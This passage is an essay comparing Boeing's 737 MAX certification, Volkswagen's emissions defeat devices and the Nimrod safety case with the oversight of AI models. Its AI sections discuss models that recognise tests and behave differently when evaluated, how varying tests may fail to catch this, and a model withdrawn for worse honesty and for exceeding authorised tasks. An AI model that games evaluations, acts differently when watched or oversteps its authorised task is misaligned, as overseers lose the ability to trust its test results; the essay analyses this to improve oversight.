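Boeing did not update the safety assessment, because it still considered high speed the critical case. The joint review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any later version of the software, including the one the FAA certified.

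Boeing relied on pilots to deal with a malfunction, assuming they would notice it within one second and respond within another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so in those four seconds the stabiliser would move just over one degree, which Boeing expected pilots to overcome. But the new version of MCAS could keep moving it for more than nine seconds before reaching its limit, whereas the old one would have stopped after little more than two.

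The four-second assumption came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The joint review found no studies to support it, and cited research in which airline pilots took much longer even when they expected a problem. One of Boeing's own test pilots needed more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about the result, and the House committee concedes that no rule required it to.

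The assessment also used a questionable calculation. Boeing classed an MCAS failure as "hazardous", so its probability could be no higher than 1 in 10 million. To meet this limit, the assessment multiplied the probability of a system failure by 1 in 1,000, to allow for how rarely the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions. The system could therefore have a failure probability as high as 1 in 10,000 and still pass. The review team considered this a non-standard use of the 1 in 1,000 figure, which in its view was meant for choosing flight tests.

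FAA test pilots knew that MCAS had become more powerful because they had flown the new version. But according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, nobody told the safety engineers who were overseeing the aircraft's systems. Boeing's risk assessments for MCAS reached the FAA in November 2016 and January 2017, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). That was two to four months before certification, too late to influence the design.

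Boeing also dropped MCAS from the draft manual for pilots. As a result, the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not fully understand the system, and most pilots did not know it existed.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a replacement sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave a false reading, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. An extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

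The FAA then reminded airlines of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. ARY News' *Boeing kept authorities in the dark on key 737 MAX design changes* reports that the agency first reviewed MCAS in detail in January 2019, nearly two years after certifying the aircraft. The 737 MAX was still flying on 10 March, when a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

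The FAA (2021) later listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands among the safety issues Boeing had to fix. The redesigned software compares readings from the two sensors the aircraft already had, so Boeing could have repaired this fault fairly easily before certification if a reviewer had insisted.

### Why the review missed the fault

**Nobody examined the whole system.** Boeing presented many of its documents as revisions of the previous 737's documents, so the description of MCAS was scattered among them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of the system, but that information about it went to disconnected groups.

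Boeing's own analysis had a similar gap. Boeing considered only the worst combination of sensor failures, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. That combination was already catastrophic, so Boeing did not repeat the analysis when it added MCAS. It therefore never worked out what would happen if a single sensor gave a false reading. That fault is milder but much more likely, and it set off MCAS in both crashes.

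**People who knew about problems did not tell the FAA.** In 2016 a Boeing employee with delegated powers raised concerns about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data within Boeing, but not with the FAA. Boeing's procedures instructed such employees to try to settle problems internally first, and to submit a summary of any conversation with the agency.

The House committee describes a "culture of concealment" at Boeing, while the joint review more cautiously describes inadequate communications. The record of the 2013 meeting favours the House committee's view, at least on how Boeing presented MCAS. But the internal procedures would have delayed bad news even in a company that was not trying to conceal anything.

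**In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of delegated staff reported "undue pressure".** That is a high figure for people whose job was to represent the regulator, though the survey doesn't show that anyone pressured them over MCAS in particular.

Government employees were also susceptible to Boeing's influence. FAA managers sometimes overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour, for instance on the 787's lightning protection. The Senate Commerce Committee found that even after the crashes, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Returning the work to officials would therefore have removed the most direct conflict of interest, but Boeing could still have influenced the review.

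**The FAA certified the 737 MAX as a modified version of an older aircraft.** A new design has to meet the latest safety rules, but under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a derivative of an approved aircraft generally has to meet them only in the parts that have changed and the parts affected by the change. Some elements of the 737 MAX still relied on the original 1967 certification. The guidance on when a change required a new certificate focused on structure and did not count new software or a new role for the pilots as substantial.

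For example, the review of changes left out the angle-of-attack sensor because Boeing had not changed it and MCAS did not affect it. But MCAS, which the previous 737 did not have, acted on the sensor's readings, so a false reading could now move the tail. The joint review therefore recommended that regulators also examine "areas affecting a change".

These failures reinforced each other. Because Boeing described MCAS as a minor addition, the FAA had less reason to review the system's safety documents itself. Once it had delegated that review to Boeing, its engineers were less likely to notice that Boeing's description was out of date. The review team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

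Yet a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The joint review agreed that they had followed the rules on derivative aircraft, although it could not determine how Boeing had shown compliance with one rule on the autopilot. Much of the MCAS review was therefore box-ticking, because the steps that Boeing and the FAA completed gave the agency's engineers little chance of finding the fault.

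### The case for delegation

Flying was extremely safe under this system. At the time of the joint review, the five-year worldwide average was one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. Accidents on US airlines had killed one passenger in more than ten years. Most other aviation authorities also delegate work to manufacturers. The review team said that even extensive delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator stays properly involved.

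Having the FAA do all the work itself would be expensive. The agency would have had to expand its oversight office more than thirtyfold to match the size of Boeing's delegated organisation, and to recruit many of the new staff from the manufacturers. If Congress required this without funding it, officials might check more documents but understand each one less well.

The safety record is good evidence for delegation in general, but weaker evidence for as much delegation as Boeing had by 2016. Many of the airliners flying in that safe decade were approved before the FAA's current programme began. Good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to the record, and could have made up for some weak design reviews.

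The most convincing defence of delegation is that it failed on the 737 MAX because the FAA did not follow its own principle of keeping new and critical work for itself. But the FAA can follow that principle only if it knows which systems are new and critical, and it depended largely on Boeing to tell it.

### Reform and the door plug

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which addresses several of these failures. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and a manager who interferes with their work breaks the law. Before the FAA delegates the review of a safety assessment, it generally has to validate the assumptions about how people will respond.

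The problem of derivative aircraft has proved harder to fix. The inspector general's office made 14 recommendations in its 2021 audit and still lists two as open, including one to update the Changed Product Rule.

The law also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated unit had left managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against staff. Managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and on who would be furloughed first.

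By then Boeing had had another serious accident. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused door opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and not put back the four bolts that held it in place. A better review of the design would not have prevented this, because the design was sound and Boeing had not followed it. The FAA limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month and increased its inspections.

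The FAA also has to clear each finished aircraft before delivery. It took this job back from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's delegated powers for three years. That September it began letting Boeing clear some of these aircraft again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. This was meant to give FAA staff more time to watch production.

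This arrangement could provide unusually good evidence about delegation. If the aircraft Boeing clears turn out to have more defects than those the FAA clears, the type of aircraft is unlikely to be the reason. The comparison would be imperfect, since factory staff may take more care when they expect a government inspector.

A reviewer of AI models who relies on the developer's own tests depends on the developer much as the FAA depended on Boeing. Anthropic's aviation-style proposal tries to reduce this dependence by using third parties. Developers also release updates as minor versions, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.2. A reviewer who checks only the changes the developer lists could miss that a new ability has made an old safeguard ineffective.

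## Volkswagen's diesel cars: passing a known test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed America's mandatory emissions tests because their software could tell a test from ordinary driving. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, pollutants linked to asthma attacks and other respiratory illnesses.

### How a car gets its certificate

A manufacturer cannot sell a car in the United States without a certificate of conformity from the EPA. The manufacturer applies for a certificate for each group of similar vehicles every model year, and supplies the results of its own emissions tests. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues a separate approval.

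The main test takes place in a laboratory, with the car's wheels turning on rollers. The car follows a published driving cycle, which is a fixed sequence of speeds, while instruments measure the exhaust. The cycle starts with a cold engine and includes a ten-minute pause before a warm restart.

Using the same cycle every time lets regulators compare results. They couldn't do that if one manufacturer tested on a flat road and another on a mountain. But because the cycle is published, manufacturers also know exactly when a car has to be clean.

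American law already addressed this problem by requiring manufacturers to describe and justify every device that adjusts the emissions controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. Some of these devices are justified, for instance because they protect the engine from damage. One that weakens the controls in normal driving without such a justification is a "defeat device", and the EPA will not certify a car that has one. But the EPA relied on manufacturers to disclose the devices.

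### Software that recognised the test

In the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, part of Volkswagen's 2017 plea agreement, the company admitted that it had cheated on American emissions tests. In 2006 its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market, where stricter emissions limits were about to take effect. Their supervisors realised they could not meet those limits with a car that enough Americans would want to buy, so the engineers wrote software that recognised the official driving cycles used in testing. The software ran the emissions controls properly during a test and made them much less effective the rest of the time.

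The software used inputs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the EPA notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

Cheating also made the cars easier to sell. In the larger 3.0-litre models, the software reduced the use of AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Using enough of it on the road would have required more frequent servicing and a bigger tank, which would have taken up boot space.

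Some engineers objected, but in November 2006 a supervisor told them to continue and not to get caught. In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put more stress on the exhaust system. They improved the detection by checking whether the steering wheel turned, which it does not do during a laboratory test. Volkswagen later installed this change in existing cars during maintenance and told customers it was meant to improve their cars.

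### Three cars on Californian roads

The test that exposed Volkswagen was cheap. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of European diesel cars on American roads. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award for the work at about $69,000.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on up to five routes in California. They identified the cars only by letter, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that the two with the highest emissions were Volkswagens. The table shows average nitrogen-oxide emissions as a multiple of the legal limit of 0.043 grams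 per kilometre. A dash means the study has no result for that car.

| Test | Volkswagen A | Volkswagen B | Third car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory certification cycle | 0.5 | 0.4 | – |
| Motorway | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Rural hills | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| San Diego | 34 | 16 | – |
| San Francisco | – | 19 | 1.2 |

The laboratory results come from CARB's own certification facility, where both Volkswagens passed easily. An honest government tester with good equipment got the wrong answer because it used the cycle that the software recognised. According to the ICCT (2015), American regulators already retested about 15% of vehicles. Retesting more of them on the same cycle would not have helped.

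The road results were too high to be a measurement error. When the researchers ran the portable equipment alongside the laboratory's, the two nitrogen-oxide readings differed by less than 20%. None of the cars showed a fault code. Each drive also started with a warm engine, which should have kept emissions down, since a diesel normally pollutes most just after a cold start.

The researchers also drove one of the Volkswagens nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the legal limit, but stayed below it on flat stretches with the cruise control set to 120 kilometres an hour. A road test on one easy route might have missed the problem too.

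The study found a large discrepancy but did not establish its cause. Thompson and colleagues suggested innocent explanations, such as a catalyst that was too small, and took the clean laboratory results as further confirmation that the Volkswagens were working as intended. They also warned against generalising from three cars. The third car's result in the hills shows that a car can stay near the limit on most roads and far exceed it on a steep one, which is a reason to distrust the laboratory cycle even where nobody has alleged fraud.

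### From questions to a confession

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. CARB and the EPA asked the company increasingly detailed questions, and CARB ran more tests. Volkswagen formed a task force to answer the questions, and its supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. For more than a year, the company offered repairs and blamed the results on driving patterns and technical problems.

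CARB could not always rely on a manufacturer's answers. In January 2015 it refused to approve the 2016 models with 3.0-litre engines until Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi gave a presentation in March denying it, and the next day CARB approved the cars, which did in fact have a defeat device.

Volkswagen needed new certificates each year, which gave the regulators more leverage. When they threatened not to certify its 2016 cars, the company risked losing sales if it stalled. On 19 August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed his supervisors' instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently in the laboratory. A supervisor admitted to the defeat device two weeks later.

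On 18 September, the EPA issued a notice of violation covering roughly 482,000 four-cylinder diesel cars, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The total rose after Audi also admitted to cheating with the 3.0-litre engines. The Department of Justice counts approximately 585,000 cars sold between 2009 and 2015, while EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the total at about 590,000. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, on top of earlier settlements.

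### The gap without a fraud

Cars can also legally perform better in the laboratory than on the road. The best evidence concerns carbon dioxide rather than nitrogen oxides. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared the official figures for about 1.3 million European cars with data from drivers' fuel records, company fleets and magazine tests. In 2001, new cars emitted about 8% more carbon dioxide than their official figures, and by 2017 they emitted 39% more.

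Over the same period, the official average fell from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, or 30%. With the gap added to each figure, the fall was from about 184 to 165 grams, or 10%. Roughly two-thirds of the official improvement therefore did not occur in actual driving. By 2017 the average customer was spending about €400 a year more on fuel than the official figures implied.

Some gap is unavoidable because driving styles and traffic vary. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review that also found a gap of 30–40%, confirms that these factors matter. But driving habits would have had to change enormously to explain the gap's growth since 2001. Tietge and colleagues attribute the growth to official figures that had become unrepresentative.

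The timing also suggests that manufacturers were designing cars for the test. The gap began to widen faster after 2007, and in 2009 the European Union adopted carbon dioxide limits with penalties for exceeding them. An earlier edition of the same research found that the gap rose sharply when manufacturers redesigned a model, when they have the most freedom to optimise it for a test.

Under the European rules that the ICCT described in 2015, regulators did not run their own tests to confirm a manufacturer's results. A production car could also emit up to 8% more carbon dioxide than the approved figure and still conform. A manufacturer could therefore submit an unusually efficient car for approval and legally sell slightly less efficient ones.

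Engineers can also choose technology that suits the test cycle. For example, a system that switches off the engine whenever the car stops will save more fuel in a test with long stops than on a motorway commute. The system is legal and useful, but the test exaggerates its value to some drivers. Gardner Web's *Emissions from Europe’s Cars 38% Worse than Ratings Indicate* reports that the ICCT blamed loopholes and particular technologies for part of the gap. The evidence does not show how much of the 39% came from each.

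The gap grew much less in the United States, as the ICCT noted in Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*. American regulators retested some cars, published the results and used five driving cycles, all of which make it harder to optimise for one test. These practices may explain part of the difference, although the two markets differ in many other ways.

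### Tests that are harder to rehearse

A week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests for defeat devices, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported. It is much harder for manufacturers to program a car to detect a test if they do not know how the agency will drive the car.

On 2 November, less than six weeks after announcing the new tests, the EPA issued a second notice, covering 3.0-litre cars that emitted up to nine times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. They included models that Audi had persuaded CARB to approve in March. The timing suggests that testing exposed a problem that questioning had not, though regulators had suspected these cars since January and knew where to look.

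European officials had been working on road tests before the scandal. The ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars. Most of its European data came from members of the European Commission's working group on adding road tests to the approval process. By November 2017 Europe had a legal limit on how much cars could exceed the pollution standards on the road, but no such limit for carbon dioxide.

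For carbon dioxide, the main change was a more realistic laboratory test, which Europe began to phase in that September. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reports that ICCT researchers predicted the test would halve the gap but warned that it contained new loopholes. The gap had already stopped growing after 2015, so the new test cannot have been the cause.

European rules also require manufacturers to disclose fuel consumption data from meters in all new cars from 2021 onwards, according to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy ‘gap’ stabilising*. These data are harder to game than a test because the meters record ordinary driving. But the meters do not measure nitrogen oxides, so they would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating.

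Checks on cars already sold are useful only if they differ from the original test. American manufacturers already had to test used cars after about 16,000 and 80,000 kilometres, yet Volkswagen sold cars with defeat devices for more than six years. A car with software that recognises the standard test cycle can pass it at any age. The West Virginia researchers detected the excess emissions because they tested the cars on the road.

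Road tests have found serious faults, but it is less clear how many they have prevented. The ICCT (2020) still listed undiscovered defeat devices among the things American regulators needed more road data to assess.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Some AI reviews have the weakness that Volkswagen exploited. Developers can train a model on the question banks used for China's filing, as manufacturers can tune a car to a known test cycle. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested.

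Unlike Volkswagen's cars, an AI model may learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use during training, without anyone designing it to. The cars could recognise a test only because engineers wrote software to do so, which they argued about in meetings and hid from regulators.

This makes the problem harder to investigate. Investigators in the Volkswagen case had documents to recover and an employee willing to talk, but an AI developer may not know that its model behaves differently in tests. Its executives could then sincerely sign a false statement that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. For the same reason, a disclosure rule like the one for defeat devices would not help.

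Varying the tests may also work less well for AI than for cars. Volkswagen's software detected tests from a few inputs that its engineers had chosen, so driving through Los Angeles was enough to take a car out of test mode. Nobody has a complete list of the clues an AI model might use to detect a test, and a capable model may recognise a test it has never seen before.

It would still help to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release, because this can reveal a discrepancy even if nobody knows the cause. The West Virginia researchers did this with Volkswagen's cars. But exhaust is much easier to measure, because a diesel car emits nitrogen oxides on every journey. A model might do something dangerous only once in many thousands of conversations, and the developer may not be allowed to read that conversation.

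## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case written to be signed

Volkswagen could prepare for its emissions test because the test never changed. A regulator can avoid that problem by asking for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company then has no fixed test to rehearse and must work out what could go wrong. But a safety case can also be a formality. In March 2005, contractors and officials finished one for the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft flown by Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF). In September 2006, a hazard listed in that safety case caused a Nimrod to catch fire and explode over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board.

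### How a safety case works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Suppose the claim is that fire will not destroy an aircraft. The safety case's author lists every place where fuel could touch something hot enough to ignite it, and argues for each that fuel cannot get there, that insulation covers the hot part, or that an extinguisher would put out the fire. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, which can include test results, analysis, historical records and expert judgement, according to guidance that Britain's Ministry of Defence, or MOD (2007), gave its project teams. Where evidence is missing, someone has to find it, change the aircraft or openly accept the risk.

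Safety cases appeal to regulators because a checklist covers only the dangers its drafters thought of, and a company can stop looking once it has ticked every item. A safety case gives the job of looking for dangers to the people who know the system best. British regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, and nuclear plants and railways had them too.

This also makes the regulator's job harder, because it takes more expertise and time to notice that a 500-page argument has left out a hot pipe than to notice that a company has skipped an item on a checklist.

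### Fuel and a hot pipe

The aircraft that exploded, XV230, had been the first Nimrod to enter RAF service, in 1969. Its manufacturers introduced the fatal flaws in three stages, fitting a hot-air duct in about 1969, a cooling system with its own hot duct in about 1979, and permanent mid-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. After that, fuel could reach 400-degree pipes in a compartment that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression.

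Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* gives the timeline for 2 September 2006. Eleven minutes after XV230 refuelled from a tanker, the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar and sent a mayday, but radio contact ended five minutes after the first warning. The pilot of a nearby Harrier reported that the aircraft had exploded.

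Investigators cut short their examination of the crash site because enemy forces were present, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. BAE Systems, the manufacturers' successor, said the cause would "never finally be determined", as quoted in *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). That is fair for the source of the fuel, which was probably an overflow during refuelling but could have been a leak. Investigators had much less doubt that the hot duct ignited the fuel.

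### Who wrote the case and who signed it

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to examine why nobody had found the flaws earlier. He published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) after almost two years. Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

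BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases, so it was analysing its own design, much as Boeing's employees did on the 737 MAX. The MOD's Nimrod project team wrote the third phase, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

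BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including the fire risk from the hot duct (Hazard H73 in the safety case). For many of the unfinished hazards, the company made only a vague recommendation for further work.

A safety case can acceptably leave hazards open, since an honest author should admit what they have not resolved. But Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately did not disclose at the 2004 handover meetings how many hazards it had left open, and gave the impression that it had finished the task.

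The project team, as customer, and QinetiQ, as adviser, could have discovered the truth by reading the reports. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team also signed, then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

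Three organisations had therefore handled the case, but this gave much less protection than it appeared to. If three checkers work independently and each has an even chance of catching a fault, all three will miss it one time in eight. If two of them sign without reading, the fault gets through half the time, even though the file still has three signatures.

In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, had helped write the case, and very few there knew it existed.

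### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork.

The fleet's long record without a catastrophic fire was some evidence of safety, but it was weaker than it looked, because the aircraft did not have the permanent refuelling equipment for the first 20 years and the RAF began using them much more heavily in the late 1990s. The fuel system had also leaked repeatedly in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had grown used to the leaks. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The safety case was four months from completion, so the project team had time to look at H73 again.

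The MOD was meanwhile trying to cut its logistics costs by 20% in five years. Aerossurance quotes a former senior officer who told the review that officers had once needed to master airworthiness, but by 2004 they had to control their budgets to get promoted. Under this pressure, a project manager who reopened a finished safety case would have added delay and expense to investigate a danger that colleagues did not believe in.

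In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems acknowledged failings in how it had applied its own procedures and apologised for them unreservedly.

### Haddon-Cave's remedies

Haddon-Cave wanted the MOD to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", stop outsourcing them to industry, and maintain a single concise one for each type of aircraft throughout its life. Front-line crews and maintainers would have a major role in writing it. He summarised the qualities he wanted in the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

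The new name changes what the author has to do. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, had argued that a safety case should claim that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe". An author who has to prove that an aircraft is safe will look for evidence that it is, while one who has to list its risks does a better job by finding more of them.

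A shorter safety case would also have helped, since signatories would have been more likely to read it, but it would not have protected against a contractor that concealed unfinished work.

Moving the work in-house removes the manufacturer's conflict of interest, but the armed forces have their own reasons to keep an aircraft flying. Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own each risk case, but a regulator that helps to write a case may be reluctant to challenge it. Kelly had warned that safety cases need one person skilled at building the argument and another skilled at challenging it, and that the challenger was too often missing.

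In *Nimrod Review*, a December 2009 statement, Haddon-Cave welcomed the MOD's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. The new Military Aviation Authority began work in April 2010. A second Nimrod safety case cost over £3 million in consultancy fees, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. That is about seven times the cost of the first.

### Was the method sound?

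Practitioners mostly blame how people use safety cases. Haddon-Cave called the method "invaluable", but he thought military safety cases had become dangerous because they gave people a false sense of security. Kelly listed seven traps for authors. In one, the author finds that something does not quite work and justifies leaving it alone because a redesign would be too expensive. In another, the author aims to produce a document instead of a convincing argument. A third trap is elaborate diagrams, which can make a weak argument look rigorous.

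*The folly of 'paper safety'*, by the safety consultancy Risktec, notes that the military had used safety cases only since 2002, while other dangerous industries had longer experience. This suggests the MOD was still learning. But experience had not prevented poor safety cases on the railways. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash heard that operators relied on consultants, wrote safety cases mainly to comply with regulations, and filled them with unnecessary detail. A former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

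The same faults appeared in two industries, which suggests that the method makes them likely. An organisation using it has to argue for its own system, and most people do that by collecting reasons why they are right. The practitioners' defence therefore holds only if somebody else reads the argument and tries to refute it.

The Nimrod is also a poor test of safety cases in general, because its safety case was written decades after the aircraft was designed. McDermid and Kelly thought it counter-productive to reconstruct, so much later, the case that engineers should have written during design. Engineers who find a hazard while designing a system can still move a pipe on a drawing, but by 2001 the MOD would have had to modify or ground a fleet.

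Haddon-Cave's defence draws on experience and is hard to test with accident statistics. Suppose a fleet loses an average of one aircraft every ten years to a hidden design flaw, and safety cases halve that rate. The fleet would have a 61% chance of losing none over the next decade, compared with 37% without safety cases, so a decade without a loss would be very weak evidence that they work. Researchers could learn more by giving engineers a design with known flaws and comparing how many they find with and without writing a safety case. Regulators could also record how often a safety case leads someone to change the system.

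### Safety cases and model reports for AI

AI developers have begun to write similar documents. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed that developers submit a safety case before training a frontier model. The case would cover the model's expected capabilities and risks, the developer's security, and its plans for testing. Outside assessors could comment, and regulators might eventually have to approve the training run.

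OpenAI published its own guidelines on 29 September 2026. They cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, but not how people use the model afterwards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* reports that OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. In November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases.

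In the European Union, developers who follow the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI write a Safety and Security Model Report on each model that could pose a "systemic risk". The Code is voluntary, but following it is one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Document | Who writes it | Who can challenge it | If it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's safety case before training | Developer | Outside assessors, later a regulator | Regulator could eventually refuse the training run |
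| OpenAI's safety case | OpenAI | OpenAI's own advisers and a board committee | OpenAI can delay or abandon its plans |
| EU model report | Developer | European Commission | Developer can still release the model, but the Commission can act afterwards |

OpenAI's guidelines include some conditions that a model could clearly fail. For example, developers should measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which further progress is blocked. They should store records of what AI agents do in a form that nobody can alter, and automatically pause a training run when monitors detect dangerous behaviour. Such conditions make it harder to start with the desired conclusion and write a safety case to support it. But OpenAI chooses the levels, and in its November post it says only that decisions "may be reviewed" by its internal Safety Advisory Group. A committee of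 its foundation's board oversees the process.

OpenAI has sometimes halted its own work. In August it held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until it had more evidence of the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In late September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and of staying within the task a user had authorised. Both decisions came before the guidelines, so they are evidence about OpenAI's willingness to act on bad results rather than about safety cases. Sam Altman described the second decision as normal, since the model would not have been good for users, so holding back a model that customers wanted would be stronger evidence of that willingness.

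In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether the guidelines would be enough, but thought fully implementing them would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice. He noted that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. If that body had access to the safety cases, it could provide some of the outside criticism those cases lack.

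Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that every company demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models cross agreed capability limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they left open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would have. They want to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calculates its scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. If a safety case relied on these scores, a reviewer would have to take its most important evidence on trust. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step.

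Even an honest author would find an AI safety case harder to write than an aircraft's. Engineers can trace where the fuel pipes run, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier model's capabilities depend on the instructions and tools people give it. They also find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their models. An author needs such a list to argue that the hazards are under control.

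The fact that earlier AI models caused no disaster is weak evidence about a new model with abilities they lacked, just as the Nimrod's first 20 years were weak evidence about refuelling in mid-air. But a developer can point to that record, which makes "safe anyway" a tempting assumption here too.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission has the legal power to challenge a model report. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

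But the Act does not make developers wait for approval. A developer could submit a weak report and release the model on schedule, leaving the Commission to find the weakness after people have started using it. Developers may write better reports to avoid a fine, provided they expect the Commission to read them critically. If the Commission only checked that each report had arrived, it would repeat the MOD's mistake despite its powers.

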